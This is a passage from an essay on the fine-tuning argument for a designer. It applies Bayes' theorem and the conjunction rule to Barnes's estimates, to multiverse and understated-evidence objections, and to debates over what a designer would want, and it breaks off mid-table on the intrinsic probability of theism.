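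The correlation is of little use for judging an individual either, because the error is so common. Suppose that 20% of a population are strong believers in conspiracy theories, and that 60% of them break the rule in some problem, compared with 40% of everyone else. Learning that a person broke the rule raises the probability that they are a strong believer only from 20% to about 27%. Concluding that the person is probably a strong believer would neglect the base rate.

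Even a strong correlation between conjunction errors and belief in God would not be evidence for or against God's existence. Some people may accept a true claim for a bad reason, and others may believe it without ever breaking the conjunction rule. But the correlation could be a good reason for believers to check their reasoning if they have never compared the probability of "a designer" with that of "a designer who wanted us".

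## How the fine-tuning argument uses probability

People tend to overrate a detail that fits the evidence, but the evidence may still be strong. Defenders of the fine-tuning argument use Bayes' theorem to work out how strongly a universe that permits life supports the existence of a designer. The answer depends on how probable such a universe is if there is a designer and if there isn't.

### Neutrons and empty space

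The equations of physics contain fixed numbers, called fundamental constants, that physicists can measure but can't calculate from the equations. In *Cosmological fine-tuning*, Lewis, Barnes and Goff (2025) count 31 of them, including a few that describe the early universe. Physicists can put other values into the same equations and work out what kind of universe would result.

The neutron is about 0.14% heavier than the proton. A hydrogen atom, which is a proton with an electron around it, is stable because it weighs slightly less than a neutron. These masses depend partly on the Higgs field, which fills space and gives electrons and quarks their mass. If the field were much weaker, each proton would capture an electron and turn into a neutron. After about a minute the universe would contain only neutrons, so there would be no atoms or chemistry. If the field were much stronger, hydrogen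 would be the only element.

The other standard example is the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space, which makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. Estimates from quantum theory are larger than the observed value by a factor of about 10^120. With that much energy in empty space, the universe would have expanded too fast for atoms to form. Stars could still form if the constant were ten or a hundred times its observed value, but not if it were far larger.

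### Barnes's version of the argument

A detailed version of the argument comes from one of these three writers, the astrophysicist Luke Barnes, in *A Reasonable Little Question*. He compares theism with naturalism, the view that the natural world is all there is and that explanations end with its most basic laws. The argument has four main steps:

1. If the evidence is much more probable on one theory than on another, it strongly favours the first theory.
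2. The probability that a life-permitting universe exists is extremely small on naturalism.
3. That probability is not extremely small on theism.
4. A life-permitting universe therefore strongly favours theism over naturalism.

The first step follows from the odds form of Bayes' theorem, and the conclusion follows from the other three steps, so the dispute is about the second and third.

To support the second step, Barnes would ideally consider every way a physical universe could have been, but nobody can list every possible law of nature. He therefore keeps the known laws and varies only their constants. He admits that this means looking where it is easiest to look. But universes with our laws should, if anything, be more favorable to life than a random selection, since we know that one of them contains life. Physicists have also considered other laws. If gravity were repulsive, matter wouldn't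 clump together, and if electromagnetism worked without quantum mechanics, atoms wouldn't be stable. Barnes knows of no law that would permit life without any fine-tuning.

His next premise is that naturalism gives no reason to expect one value of a constant over another, because on naturalism nothing lies deeper than the ultimate laws. He spreads the probability over the possible values much as physicists do when they estimate a constant from data. For the cosmological constant and the Higgs field, the range ends at the Planck scale, where particles would be so heavy that current theories stop working because they don't combine gravity with quantum mechanics. For the masses of three light particles relative to the Higgs field, he expects values around 1.

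| Constant | Probability of a life-permitting value, at most |
|---|---|
| Cosmological constant | 1 in 10^90 |
| Strength of the Higgs field | 1 in 10^33 |
| Masses of the up quark, down quark and electron | 1 in 10^13 |
| All of these together | 1 in 10^136 |

Barnes's limits are generous. For the cosmological constant, he excludes only values so large that the universe would collapse, or stop forming any structure, after one second. He also leaves out constants whose origin physicists don't understand well. Multiplying the three figures assumes that the constants are independent, which is reasonable if they are fundamental. If a deeper law connected them, the product could be as wrong as it was for Sober's two-headed coins.

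For the third step, Barnes imagines a list of n reasons God might have had for creating a universe, one of which is to create physical life. He argues that if we knew nothing about God's reasons, we couldn't justify giving that one a probability much below 1/n, and that there are nowhere near 10^136 comparably plausible reasons. The most disputed part of this step is whether a designer would want life at all, which depends on what the hypothesis includes about the designer's aims.

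### Favouring a designer and making one probable

Barnes concludes that the evidence favours theism over naturalism. That is different from concluding that theism is probable, which also requires a prior.

In *Clarifying the Case for Cosmic Design* (Internet Infidels, 2008), the philosopher Robin Collins imagines someone rolling a die twenty times and getting a jumble of numbers. The probability of getting that exact sequence by chance is less than 1 in 3.6 million billion. But if a demon loves this sequence and controls the die, the sequence is certain. The likelihood ratio therefore favours the demon hypothesis by more than 3.6 million billion to 1, yet nobody should believe in the demon.

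The conjunction rule helps to explain why. "A demon controls the die and loves exactly this sequence" adds a condition to "a demon controls the die". If every sequence is equally likely to be the demon's favourite, the added condition lowers the prior by a factor of 3.6 million billion, which cancels the equal increase in the probability of the sequence.

Collins deals with such cases by counting evidence in favour of a hypothesis only if people had some reason to hold it beforehand. Theism qualifies, because people believed in God long before anyone knew about fine-tuning. Even so, he accepts that fine-tuning is evidence for theism but does not show that theism is likely to be true.

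Draper (2008), in *Collins’ Case for Cosmic Design*, says Collins would also need to show that the fine-tuning evidence outweighs the combination of any difference in the prior probabilities of theism and naturalism and any evidence on the other side, such as terrible undeserved suffering. Even if theism were then much more probable than naturalism, it could still be improbable, because both could be false, as they would be if there were a god of limited power.

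### The base-rate test

A sceptic might say that fine-tuning is like the witness's testimony in the taxi problem, which still left a blue cab less likely than a green one because so few cabs were blue. The objection is reasonable in form, so it is worth testing with numbers.

Suppose a designer would very probably have made something else, so that the probability of a life-permitting universe given a designer is only one in a billion, or 10^-9. If the probability without a designer is 10^-136, the likelihood ratio is

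10^-9 / 10^-136 = 10^127.

Suppose the sceptic's prior odds for a designer are 1 to 10^18. The posterior odds are then 10^109 to 1 in favour of a designer. The sceptic would need prior odds of 1 to 10^127 to end up undecided. By comparison, the probability of picking one particular atom at random from the observable universe is roughly 1 in 10^80.

The witness's likelihood ratio was only 4, so a fairly low base rate could outweigh it. The ratio in the fine-tuning argument is too large for a merely low prior to outweigh. Whether anyone could justify a prior of 1 in 10^127 depends on how we set a starting probability for God, but a general feeling that a designer is far-fetched is far from enough to justify one. A sceptic would do better to challenge the figure of 10^-136.

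### An unlimited range of values

Some critics think that a probability like Barnes's makes no sense. According to Hawthorne and Isaacs's *Misapprehensions about the Fine-Tuning Argument* (2017), McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup argued that a constant might have any value up to infinity and that we can't spread a probability evenly over an unlimited range. If we divide the range into stretches from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and so on without end, the probabilities of all the stretches must add up to 1. But if each stretch has a probability of zero, the total is zero, and if each has the same probability above zero, the total is infinite.

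A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Jason Waller's book on fine-tuning describes a strange result of using a probability of zero anyway. Any limited range of life-permitting values is then infinitely small compared with the whole range of possible values. A universe that permitted life across an enormous range of values, which nobody would call fine-tuned, would therefore seem just as remarkable as one that permitted it only in a tiny range.

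Barnes replies that his ranges are finite. The Planck scale limits the cosmological constant and the Higgs field, and he can drop the particle masses if necessary, which leaves a probability of 1 in 10^123. He adds that physicists need to assign probabilities to the values of constants to test any theory that contains them, so the objection would also count against much of physics. This is a good answer to the claim that no sensible distribution exists. But a limit on where a theory works isn't necessarily a limit on the values a constant could have had, and there may be several sensible distributions.

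The probability of a life-permitting value depends heavily on the choice of distribution. Barnes spreads the probability evenly over the size of the cosmological constant, so almost all of it falls on values near the maximum. Spreading it evenly over the powers of ten from 10^-180 to 1, with 1 as the maximum, would instead put half of it below 10^-90. The chance of a life-permitting value would then rise from 1 in 10^90 to 1 in 2. Barnes rejects this kind of distribution because zero is also a possible value, and without an arbitrary lowest power of ten the probabilities wouldn't add up to 1. But even if this distribution isn't the right one, it can still be a reason to doubt a figure as extreme as 10^-90.

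In *Screams for Explanation* (2018), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that physicists who call a tiny number improbable are reasoning in a circle, because they have already assumed a distribution in which tiny numbers are improbable. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, answers that the probabilities describe our own uncertainty about a constant, so they require neither a random draw nor an extra assumption about nature. Fowlie is right that this is a legitimate use of probability, but it makes the probability depend on what a reasonable person would have expected.

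Hawthorne and Isaacs think we do know from physics what to expect. Several contributions to the cosmological constant, each about 10^120 times its final value, somehow cancel almost completely. They compare this to a billionaire couple who spend lavishly and find, ten years in a row, that gains on their shares have offset the year's spending to within a dollar. An accountant would be suspicious even without an exact probability distribution.

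However, the physics is least secure for the cosmological constant. Profumo (2026), in *What Naturalness Measures*, points out that without gravity, only differences in the energy of empty space have any effect. To judge which total is natural, physicists would need to know how this energy produces gravity at the Planck scale, and they have no reliable theory of that. If we leave this constant out, Barnes's figure becomes 1 in 10^46, which is still tiny.

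### A small doubt about a very small number

Someone who finds Barnes's calculation convincing still can't be completely sure of it, and a small doubt changes the result more than one would expect. The probability of the evidence is 10^-136 if there is no designer and the calculation is also right about the laws and ranges. Assuming only that there is no designer, the probability of the evidence is an average over all the ways there could be no designer, weighted by their probabilities.

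Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to the calculation being badly wrong if there is no designer, and supposes that a life-permitting universe would then have a probability of 1 in 10. She has to judge this 1% as if she didn't yet know that life exists. The average is

0.99 × 10^-136 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001.

The first term contributes practically nothing.

| Probability of the evidence given a designer | Likelihood ratio if the calculation is certainly right | Likelihood ratio with a 1% doubt |
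|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 × 10^135 for a designer | 500 for a designer |
| 1 in a billion | 10^127 for a designer | 1,000,000 against a designer |

A likelihood ratio of 500 is still strong evidence, but the base rate matters again. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, the posterior probability of a designer is about 5%. The assumption of one in a billion, which seemed harmless earlier, now makes the evidence count against a designer.

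Waller's reviewer mentions a related argument by Eric Rasmusen and Eric Hedin, who adapt David Hume's reasoning about miracles. They argue that if a coincidence is improbable enough, we have more reason to doubt the underlying science than to accept the coincidence.

Barnes argues that deeper laws could make the universe look more fine-tuned as easily as less, so the two possibilities cancel. They don't cancel in an average, because replacing 10^-136 with 10^-200 in some cases lowers the average by almost nothing, while replacing it with 0.1 in a few cases raises it enormously. His stronger reply is that physicists have not found a single law that makes life likely, which is a reason to make the doubt much smaller than 1%. But to keep the average near 10^-136, the doubt would have to be about 1 in 10^135. Nobody is entitled to that much certainty about a physical calculation, and it isn't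 obvious that anybody is entitled to prior odds of 10^127 to 1 against a designer.

### Many universes

Life could be probable without a designer if there were a multiverse, a very large collection of universes with different constants. Most would be lifeless, but a few would permit life, and living beings could only find themselves in one of those. Geraint Lewis favours this explanation in his part of *Cosmological fine-tuning*, although he calls it "barely a hypothesis".

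Pruss (2023) describes the difficulty in *The multiverse objection to the fine-tuning argument for theism*. If a fine-tuned universe is moderately likely on theism and nearly certain on naturalism with a rich multiverse, the evidence moderately favours the multiverse. For example, probabilities of 1/2 and 1 give a ratio of 2, which only doubles the odds, so the conclusion depends largely on the priors.

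Even an improbable multiverse can weaken the argument. Suppose a person thinks that if there is no designer, there is a 1% probability of a multiverse that almost certainly contains life. The probability of the evidence without a designer is then about 1% or more. Since the probability of the evidence given a designer can't exceed 100%, the likelihood ratio for any designer is at most about 100.

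Draper applies the conjunction rule to the atheist's position. "There is no designer and only one universe" adds a condition to "there is no designer", so it can't be more probable. He asks why an atheist would defend the narrower claim when it also explains the evidence worse. In his view, an argument that defeats only the narrower claim does not defeat naturalism.

Barnes objects that cosmologists have no agreed theory of the multiverse with known equations and constants. Many versions also contain infinitely many universes, which makes it unclear how to say that one kind of universe is more common than another. A multiverse that produces life may also need fine-tuning of its own. These are all reasons to give a life-producing multiverse a low probability, but even a probability of 1 in 10,000 would limit the likelihood ratio for a designer to about 10,000.

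The philosopher Philip Goff has a more radical objection. Sara enters a casino, and the first person she sees is on an extraordinary winning streak. She concludes that the casino must be full. A full casino does make it more probable that somebody will win big, but it doesn't make it more probable that this person will. In the same way, Goff argues, other universes make it more probable that some universe permits life but not that ours does. *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?* (Goff, 2024) examines the charge that inferring a multiverse commits this error, known as the inverse gambler's fallacy.

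The usual answer is that Sara could have seen someone losing, whereas we could not have found ourselves in a dead universe. Goff replies by adding a sniper who will kill Sara before she sees anything unless the first person in the room is winning. Sara then could not have seen anyone losing, but her inference still seems wrong. If Goff is right, the multiverse doesn't make our evidence any more probable. Philosophers remain divided, so it would be rash to rely on either the multiverse or Goff's objection alone.

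### Understated evidence

So far the only evidence considered has been that a life-permitting universe exists. We know much more than that, and Draper argues that some of the other facts favour naturalism. He describes a prosecutor who tells the jury that the defendant bought a knife a few days before a stabbing, but doesn't mention that it was a butter knife. Draper calls this the fallacy of understated evidence, which is using a general fact (the defendant bought a knife) to support a hypothesis when a more specific known fact about the same subject (it was a butter knife) fails to support it.

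In the Linda problem, the added detail was part of the hypothesis and could only lower its probability. Draper's details are part of the evidence. They lower the likelihood on every hypothesis, and what matters is which likelihood falls further:

P(life and details | H) = P(life | H) × P(details | life and H).

The likelihood ratios therefore multiply. If the existence of life favours a designer by 500 to 1, and the details, given that there is life, favour the absence of a designer by 1,000 to 1, the full evidence favours the absence of a designer by 2 to 1.

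Hawthorne and Isaacs note that we know not only that the constants permit life but also their approximate values. But those values don't seem special apart from permitting life, so the extra information should have little effect on the comparison.

Draper's main example is human beings. An all-powerful God could have made countless kinds of intelligent creatures far more impressive than us, while undirected natural processes would be more likely to produce modest intelligence. Humans are also selfish, short-lived and ignorant about moral and religious questions. He adds that if there is only one universe, any life must be in it, whereas God might have created many universes. The Secular Frontier's *Paul Draper, the Fallacy of Understated Evidence, Theism, and Naturalism* (2011) lists two further facts he has used: the universe isn't teeming with life, and intelligent life evolved.

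Collins replies that the point about this universe is a tautology, because we can only identify "this universe" as the one we inhabit, so humans live in it by definition. If he is right, his reply also weakens Goff's objection to the multiverse, which depends on treating "this universe permits life" as extra evidence. A defender of design therefore can't easily use both Collins's reply and Goff's objection.

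Collins replies to the point about human weakness by saying that God could have created more impressive beings elsewhere as well. He only has to show that vulnerable creatures like us add something good, such as the chance to be brave in real danger or to make a real difference to someone else's life. This reasonably answers the complaint that humans are unimpressive, but it raises what he considers a more serious problem. A world in which creatures can help one another is also one in which they can suffer, so he has to include suffering in the evidence. He thinks the full evidence still favours theism over a single undesigned universe unless we have good reason to think that evil is very improbable on theism.

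How much Draper's objection matters depends on the earlier calculations. If the existence of life favoured a designer by 10^127 to 1, no plausible estimate of how surprising human beings are would reverse that result. If doubts about the calculation reduce the ratio to a few hundred to 1, facts about human weakness and suffering could outweigh it.

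## Building the designer's aims into the hypothesis

Whether fine-tuning is evidence for or against a designer can depend on how likely a designer would be to make a universe that permits life. We can't work out that probability from physics, because it depends on what the designer wanted.

Several philosophers think we have no idea what a designer would want to make. Donahue collects their arguments in *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning*. Graham Oppy doubts that the bare hypothesis of an intelligent designer implies much about the universe, and Jan Narveson points out that a super-creator could have made any universe. It might have wanted a single iron atom, or fourteen argon atoms scattered over billions of light years. Sober adds that we recognise human designs because we know roughly what human beings make and why. The less a designer resembles a human being, the less we know about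 what it would make and why.

Neil Manson worries about how many options God would have. An all-powerful God could make minds without bodies, or keep creatures alive by miracle in a universe whose physics would otherwise kill them. If we know of no preference among these options, the probability of a fine-tuned universe with life is the number of ways to make one divided by the total number of ways to make a universe, which nobody knows.

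Insisting that fine-tuning is very improbable by chance doesn't help. Donahue explains why with a poker example from the philosopher Michael Rota. A dealer who gives himself three royal flushes in a row is almost certainly cheating. The chance of dealing those exact three hands from a fair deck is about 1 in 1.8 × 10^19, but any other three exact hands are just as unlikely. The royal flushes are suspicious because a cheat would want them. If we had no idea which hands cheats want, they would be no more suspicious than three worthless hands.

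Collins defends the fine-tuning argument, but in his Internet Infidels essay he agrees with Draper that fine-tuning gives us no reason to believe in a generic designer, because that hypothesis includes nothing about the designer's motives.

### Waller's repair

Jason Waller proposes adding a motive by testing the claim that some god-like being wanted intelligent life to evolve in our universe. He argues that detectives do the same when they test "Smith murdered Charles" rather than "Smith did something at the crime scene". If the designer wanted life and was able to get it, a life-permitting universe is certain, and the objection about unknown aims seems to disappear.

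Donahue replies that Waller's hypothesis is a conjunction. Write D for "there is a designer", L for "the designer wanted life" and E for "the universe permits life". By the product rule,

P(D and L) = P(D) × P(L | D).

P(L | D) is the probability that a designer would want life, and Oppy, Sober and Manson say we don't know it. The likelihood of the generic hypothesis depended on this probability implicitly, and now it is part of the prior of the specific one. The evidence may raise the specific claim's probability enormously, but we can't work out the final probability without knowing the prior.

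The repair also can't improve the final result. P(E) cancels when we compare two hypotheses, so we only need each one's prior times its likelihood:

specific: P(D and L) × P(E | D and L) = P(D and L and E)

generic: P(D) × P(E | D) = P(D and E)

"D and L and E" adds a condition to "D and E", so by the conjunction rule it can't be more probable. The two probabilities differ by P(D and E and not L), the probability that there is a designer who wanted something else and the universe permits life anyway. If that probability is zero, the two are equal. Otherwise the generic claim is more probable.

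"Smith murdered Charles" is also less probable than "Smith did something", both before and after the evidence. The method still works for detectives because they can investigate whether Smith owed Charles money or had threatened him, and they know a good deal about what people do in such situations. In poker, adding the aim of getting good hands to the cheating hypothesis barely lowers its probability, because nearly every cheat wants good hands.

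### A demon with a favourite sequence

If the designer is a demon, such as the one that controlled Collins's die, adding the aim to the hypothesis lowers its prior probability by the same factor as it raises the probability of the evidence. Donahue borrows a similar case from the philosopher Tyler Hildebrand, in which someone tosses a coin ten times and gets a jumble of heads and tails. The probability of that exact sequence is 1/1,024.

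Suppose we give an interfering demon a prior probability of one in a million and treat each of the 1,024 sequences as equally likely to be its favourite. The hypothesis that the demon favours our sequence then starts at about one in a billion, and the tosses raise it 1,024-fold, to one in a million. The hypothesis of a demon with an unspecified favourite stays at one in a million, because it gives our sequence the same probability as a fair coin does. The tosses have only ruled out the other 1,023 possible favourites and moved their probability to the remaining one.

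In a second version of Collins's die example, occultists announce in front of reliable witnesses, days before he rolls, that a demon called Goodal has revealed her favourite number and wants it to turn up in his rolls. The number then turns up. Suppose a similar announcement in the coin example persuades us that a demon, if there is one, has an even chance of favouring the announced sequence, but leaves the probability of a demon at one in a million. The sequence is then about 512 times as probable with a demon as without one, and seeing it raises the probability of a demon to about 1 in 2,000. That is still low, and Collins accepts that we might have other reasons to reject Goodal. But the tosses now support even the generic demon, because we had a reason to expect this aim before we saw the result.

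The same reasoning applies to people who reject a designer. A naturalist could build the evidence into the hypothesis and say "there is no designer, and the only universe happens to permit life". This makes life certain, but Collins objects that it only moves the improbability from the evidence to the hypothesis. He compares it to a defendant whose fingerprints are on the murder weapon and who claims that somebody else with almost identical fingerprints held it. The story fits the evidence perfectly but is a bad defence, because an innocent person is very unlikely to have such a double. Collins calls this "probabilistic tension", meaning that one part of a hypothesis is very improbable given another part. Whether "a designer who wanted life" has the same defect depends again on P(L | D).

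### A thousand possible aims

Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability of a designer is 0.01 and that the designer has one of a thousand equally likely aims. One aim leads to a universe with life, and the other 999 never do. If there is no designer, the probability of a life-permitting universe is one in a million.

The hypothesis of a designer who wanted life has a prior of 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 and a likelihood of 1. The hypothesis of a generic designer has a prior of 0.01 and a likelihood of 0.001, because only one aim in a thousand leads to life. P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood for "designer" and "no designer", which is 0.00001 + 0.00000099 = 0.00001099.

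| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A designer who wanted life | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.00001 | 91% |
| A designer | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 91% |
| No designer | 0.99 | 0.000001 | 0.00000099 | 9% |

(The last column adds up to more than 100% because the first two claims are nested.)

The probability of the specific claim has risen about 91,000-fold and that of the generic claim only 91-fold, but the two are now equal, because we assumed that no other aim ever leads to life. Someone who judges a claim by how much the evidence helps it, as many people seem to do with Linda, would wrongly conclude that a designer who wanted life is far more credible than a designer with any aim.

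That assumption is hard to defend. Constants that permit life also permit rocks, as Hawthorne and Isaacs note, and they think that whether to believe in a God who wanted life or a God who wanted rocks depends on the priors. A designer who only wanted rocks, or stars, might well need constants quite close to ours and get living beings as a side effect. So let each of the other 999 aims sometimes produce a life-permitting universe:

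| How often each other aim leads to life | A designer who wanted life | A designer | No designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 48% | 95% | 5% |
| 1 time in 100 | 9% | 99% | 1% |

In the second row, the other aims together contribute 0.01 × 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.00001, roughly as much as the aim of making life does. This nearly doubles the generic designer's product. The specific designer's product stays the same but becomes a smaller share of the total. In the last row, the evidence makes it almost certain that there was a designer and probable that the designer had some other aim.

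The figure of a thousand aims was arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. If there are a million equally likely aims and only one leads to life, a designer makes life exactly as probable as chance does. The probability of a designer who wanted life rises a million-fold, from 1 in 100 million to 1%, while the probability of a generic designer stays at 1%. With a billion aims, the probability of a generic designer falls from 1% to about 1 in 100,000. Defenders of the argument therefore need some reason to think that life is a fairly probable aim.

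### Stars that spell out a creed

A common reply to Oppy and the others is that their scepticism goes too far. Hawthorne and Isaacs imagine finding the opening of the Gospel of John written inside every atom. Another example is the stars rearranging themselves to spell out the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of Christian belief. Either would obviously be excellent evidence for God. Barnes turns this into a test, by which we should reject an objection to the fine-tuning argument if it would also defeat the argument from one of these marvels, unless the cases differ in a relevant way.

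The two sceptical arguments do badly on this test. If God's mind is too unlike ours for us to guess what God would do, we can't guess that God would write in the stars. If the problem is the number of options, it arises here too, because an all-powerful being could reveal itself in countless ways besides writing in English in the stars. Manson answers that a person can doubt some claims about God's aims without doubting all of them. Donahue agrees in general, but notes that this reply isn't available to someone who argues that God's mind is simply too different from ours, as Manson himself has.

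Still, the test shows only that the sceptics' arguments prove too much. Donahue says that it doesn't establish that God would probably want life, or even that the probability isn't terribly small. The marvels also differ from the constants. The creed is in a human language and repeats what many people already believed about God, so we don't have to infer the aim from the stars alone. In that respect it is like the occultists' announcement. Long before anyone knew about fine-tuning, religious people said that God wanted there to be living creatures. But living creatures already existed when they said it, whereas the occultists named the number before the rolls. The religious tradition is therefore much weaker evidence about the aim than the announcement was, although it isn't worthless, since the believers had other reasons for thinking that God is good.

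Donahue has a better parallel for a non-religious designer. Suppose that astronomers found the first thousand digits of π in the temperature variations of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. He thinks we would infer an intelligence, even if we worried that it might not care about mathematics. His explanation is that π is significant in itself, and he thinks life is too. This is a good case against total scepticism, but it is less clear that it extends to life. Digits of π in the sky would look like a message, which its sender presumably wanted somebody to read, whereas the constants of physics don't look like one.

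### A generous one in a billion

Some defenders skip the question of the designer's aims and offer a probability so low that a sceptic would seem unreasonable to refuse it. Manson's *How not to be generous to fine-tuning sceptics* (2018) describes a defender who stipulates that the probability of a life-permitting universe given God is one in a billion, remarks that "only the most hardened sceptic would refuse odds like that", and points out that the argument still succeeds. Hawthorne and Isaacs similarly think that, given any ordinary uncertainty about what God likes, the chance that God would make a universe like this is far greater than 1 in 10^120.

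Donahue rightly answers that a low probability by chance doesn't imply a higher one given God. His chance of winning the lottery is tiny, and it is just as tiny if God exists, since there is no reason to think God wants him in particular to win. Even a figure as low as one in a billion is a claim about the designer's aims and needs a reason. It is also large compared with the probability by chance only if that probability is as tiny as Barnes's figure, and a small doubt about his calculation is enough to make it much higher.

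Refusing to assign any number also causes problems. Barnes asks when we may declare a probability unknowable, since the purpose of probability is to deal with uncertainty. Calculating the posterior probability of any theory requires P(E), which averages the likelihoods of all the alternatives. If one alternative has no likelihood, P(E) is undefined and no theory can have a posterior. Scientists would therefore have to stop calculating posteriors whenever someone proposed a designer with unknown aims.

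Donahue prefers to represent a person's confidence as a range, and to use the range from 0 to 1 for a claim about which the person has no evidence. This avoids Barnes's problem, but in the example, a range of 0 to 1 for the likelihood of life given a designer means that the posterior probability of a designer could be anything from 0 to 99.99%. Someone in this position can't say whether fine-tuning is evidence for or against a designer. The position is consistent, and probably the best form of the sceptics' objection, but a person can hold it only if there is no evidence at all about what a designer would want.

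### Counting the reasons

Barnes tries to derive an estimate from ignorance itself. Using a simple model, he arrives at a value of at least 1/n, where n is the number of comparably plausible reasons for creating a universe. He counts "to make X" and "to avoid making X" as separate reasons, and the last entry on his list covers every reason he hasn't thought of, as well as no reason at all. He also assumes that none of the other reasons leads to life, which is the assumption least favourable to his conclusion.

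Donahue objects that the list of possible aims has no end. A designer might want black holes, or exactly three electrons, or a cosmological constant just outside the range that permits life. He takes another example from Goff. The strength of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, is 0.007. Suppose that only a strength of 0.009 would give a universe with precisely 10^80 neutrons. Then 0.009 is "fine-tuned" for having 10^80 neutrons, and a designer might have chosen it for that reason. Every set of constants is fine-tuned for some outcome if we describe the outcome precisely enough.

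Barnes replied, in correspondence that Donahue reports, that the alternatives have to be as plausible as the aim of making life. This is reasonable, but it means that the argument depends on how plausible the aims are rather than how many there are. Simplicity can't make life the more plausible aim, at least if it means a short description, since "to make black holes" is as short as "to make life".

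Another difficulty is that the probability depends on how we list the possible aims. If we list two, "to make life" and "anything else", and treat them as equally likely out of ignorance, the probability that the designer aims to make life is 1/2. If we replace "anything else" with a billion entries for different kinds of lifeless universe, it falls to about one in a billion. We could raise it again by splitting the aim of making life into thousands of more specific aims, one for every kind of creature a designer might like. We know no more about the designer in one case than in another.

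### Life as something worth making

Rota offers a reason to put life ahead of the neutrons. He argues that rational beings with bodies are valuable, and not just to themselves, so any designer would have a good reason to make a universe in which they can exist. We can see no comparable reason to make three iron atoms. He adds the principle that if we can see a powerful reason for an agent to do something and no similarly powerful reason against it, we should give the agent's doing it a non-negligible probability.

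This is the most promising reply, and Donahue accepts it. It is also how we usually predict what strangers will do when we know little about them. Hildebrand and Metcalf use a similar idea in *The Nomological Argument for the Existence of God*, where they argue from nature's following mathematical laws at all. Certain moral and aesthetic goods can exist only in a regular world, so an agent might prefer such a world even if it isn't all-powerful or good. They claim only that the probability of this isn't terribly low. They avoid arguing from the exact laws we have, because it is extremely improbable that God would choose exactly those.

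An obvious objection is that value might be only something human beings project onto the world. Donahue replies that the argument doesn't require certainty that value is objective. If the probability that it is objective is one in a billion, and the probability that a designer would then make life is also one in a billion, the product is 10^-18, still far more than Barnes's 10^-136. But this reply again relies on Barnes's figure. Rota's argument can help someone with a small doubt about Barnes's calculation only if it makes the designer's aim reasonably probable, and it is better to defend the argument as doing so.

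The harder objection is that a designer might not care about what is valuable. It might simply enjoy universes with three iron atoms. Donahue finds it difficult to say exactly where this goes wrong and relies on the case of π. The product rule at least shows what is at stake:

P(L | D) ≥ P(the designer cares about value | D) × P(L | D and the designer cares about value).

If one possible designer in a hundred, weighted by probability, cares about value, and one in ten of those would make life, P(L | D) is at least 1 in 1,000, as in the worked example. Anyone who accepts figures like these has a real argument for a designer if the probability of life by chance is one in a million. Someone who thinks caring about value is peculiar to humans will put the one-in-a-hundred figure much lower.

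Collins avoids this step by starting from theism. In his view, a perfectly free and all-knowing God has no bodily needs or inherited cravings, so God's desires come entirely from seeing what is good. If God exists and creatures like us are a good thing overall, it is no surprise that God wanted them, so adding "wanted life" to theism lowers its probability only a little. The main drop in probability comes in the earlier step from a designer to a perfectly good one.

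But Draper raises the possibility that animal suffering before humans existed makes the total value of the universe negative, in which case a designer moved by value would not have made it. Donahue replies that we can't judge the total. The universe may contain far more intelligent life than we know of, and for all we know the good outweighs the bad.

This reply resembles sceptical theism, the view that we shouldn't expect to understand God's reasons for allowing evil. Many theists use that view to answer the argument from suffering, but it fits badly with the claim that we can see why God would want life. Donahue (2024), in *Sceptical theism undermines the fine-tuning argument. Mostly*, concludes that the usual arguments for sceptical theism undercut the fine-tuning argument, with one exception. Boyce (2026), in *Sceptical theists can endorse the fine-tuning argument*, grants that standard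 versions of the two positions conflict over how much moral insight we have into what God is likely to do, but thinks a sceptical theist can still accept the fine-tuning argument.

The conflict is more serious the less we know about what a good God would do. Someone who thinks it is a toss-up whether a universe with creatures like us is good overall should roughly halve the probability that a good God would make one, and a factor of two hardly matters here. But someone who thinks we have no grasp of God's reasons can't use Rota's argument, and the probability could again be anywhere from 0 to 1.

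Even a designer who wanted conscious beings might not need fine-tuned physics. Theists believe that God is a mind without a body, so Manson asks why God's creatures should have bodies. Neil Sinhababu points out that God could have chosen different laws connecting minds with matter, so that two electrons could have rich mental lives and fall in love. Such a universe would not need fine-tuned constants.

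Donahue concedes that he can't estimate how probable physical life in particular is if God exists. He compares the problem to a murder trial in which the defendant's fingerprint is on the barrel of the gun. The defence lawyer objects that nobody can say how probable it is that a guilty person would touch that exact spot. This is true but irrelevant, since the spot is no more predictable if the defendant is innocent. Donahue likewise takes the laws connecting minds with brains as given and asks how probable the constants are with and without a designer.

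The comparison works only if those laws are no more surprising if God exists than if he doesn't. Sinhababu thinks they are more surprising, because a God who wanted minds would probably let almost anything have one. Donahue answers that a world of electrons in love sounds chaotic, and that we can't tell whether it would be better than ours. If Sinhababu is even partly right, the laws are evidence against a designer who wanted minds, and we have to multiply the likelihood ratio for the constants by a factor below 1.

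Manson also raises the puzzle that if God is infinitely valuable, a world containing God and some creatures is no more valuable than one containing God alone, so God would have no reason to create anything. Donahue replies that God could create people for their own sake, so that they can be happy, without trying to increase total value. But this motive requires a generous designer, and generosity is a further condition that the hypothesis of "a designer" doesn't include.

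## How the starting probability of God is set

Theism adds generosity, unlimited power and unlimited knowledge to the idea of a bare "designer". These appear to be three conditions, each of which lowers the probability, but some philosophers think they amount to one simple idea that lowers it very little. The disagreement is about intrinsic probability, the probability a hypothesis has from its content alone, before any evidence. Miller (2018), in *The intrinsic probability of theism*, prefers this term to "prior probability" because a prior may already reflect earlier evidence.

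### God's share of the designer

God might have existed without making anything, so theism alone doesn't entail that anyone designed the universe. Once we add that God set up the universe, it does, and by the conjunction rule the claim can't be more probable than "a designer set up the universe". Nobody in the debate needs to deny this. The dispute is about how much of the generic claim's probability belongs to God:

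P(God set up the universe) = P(a designer did) × P(it was God | a designer did).

The rule requires only that the last factor, God's share, is at most 1. Suppose two people each give a generic designer an intrinsic probability of 10%, but one thinks God's share is 80% and the other 5%. They then learn something that is 100 times as probable with a designer, whatever the designer is like, as without one.

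| | God's share is 80% | God's share is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A designer, before the evidence | 10% | 10% |
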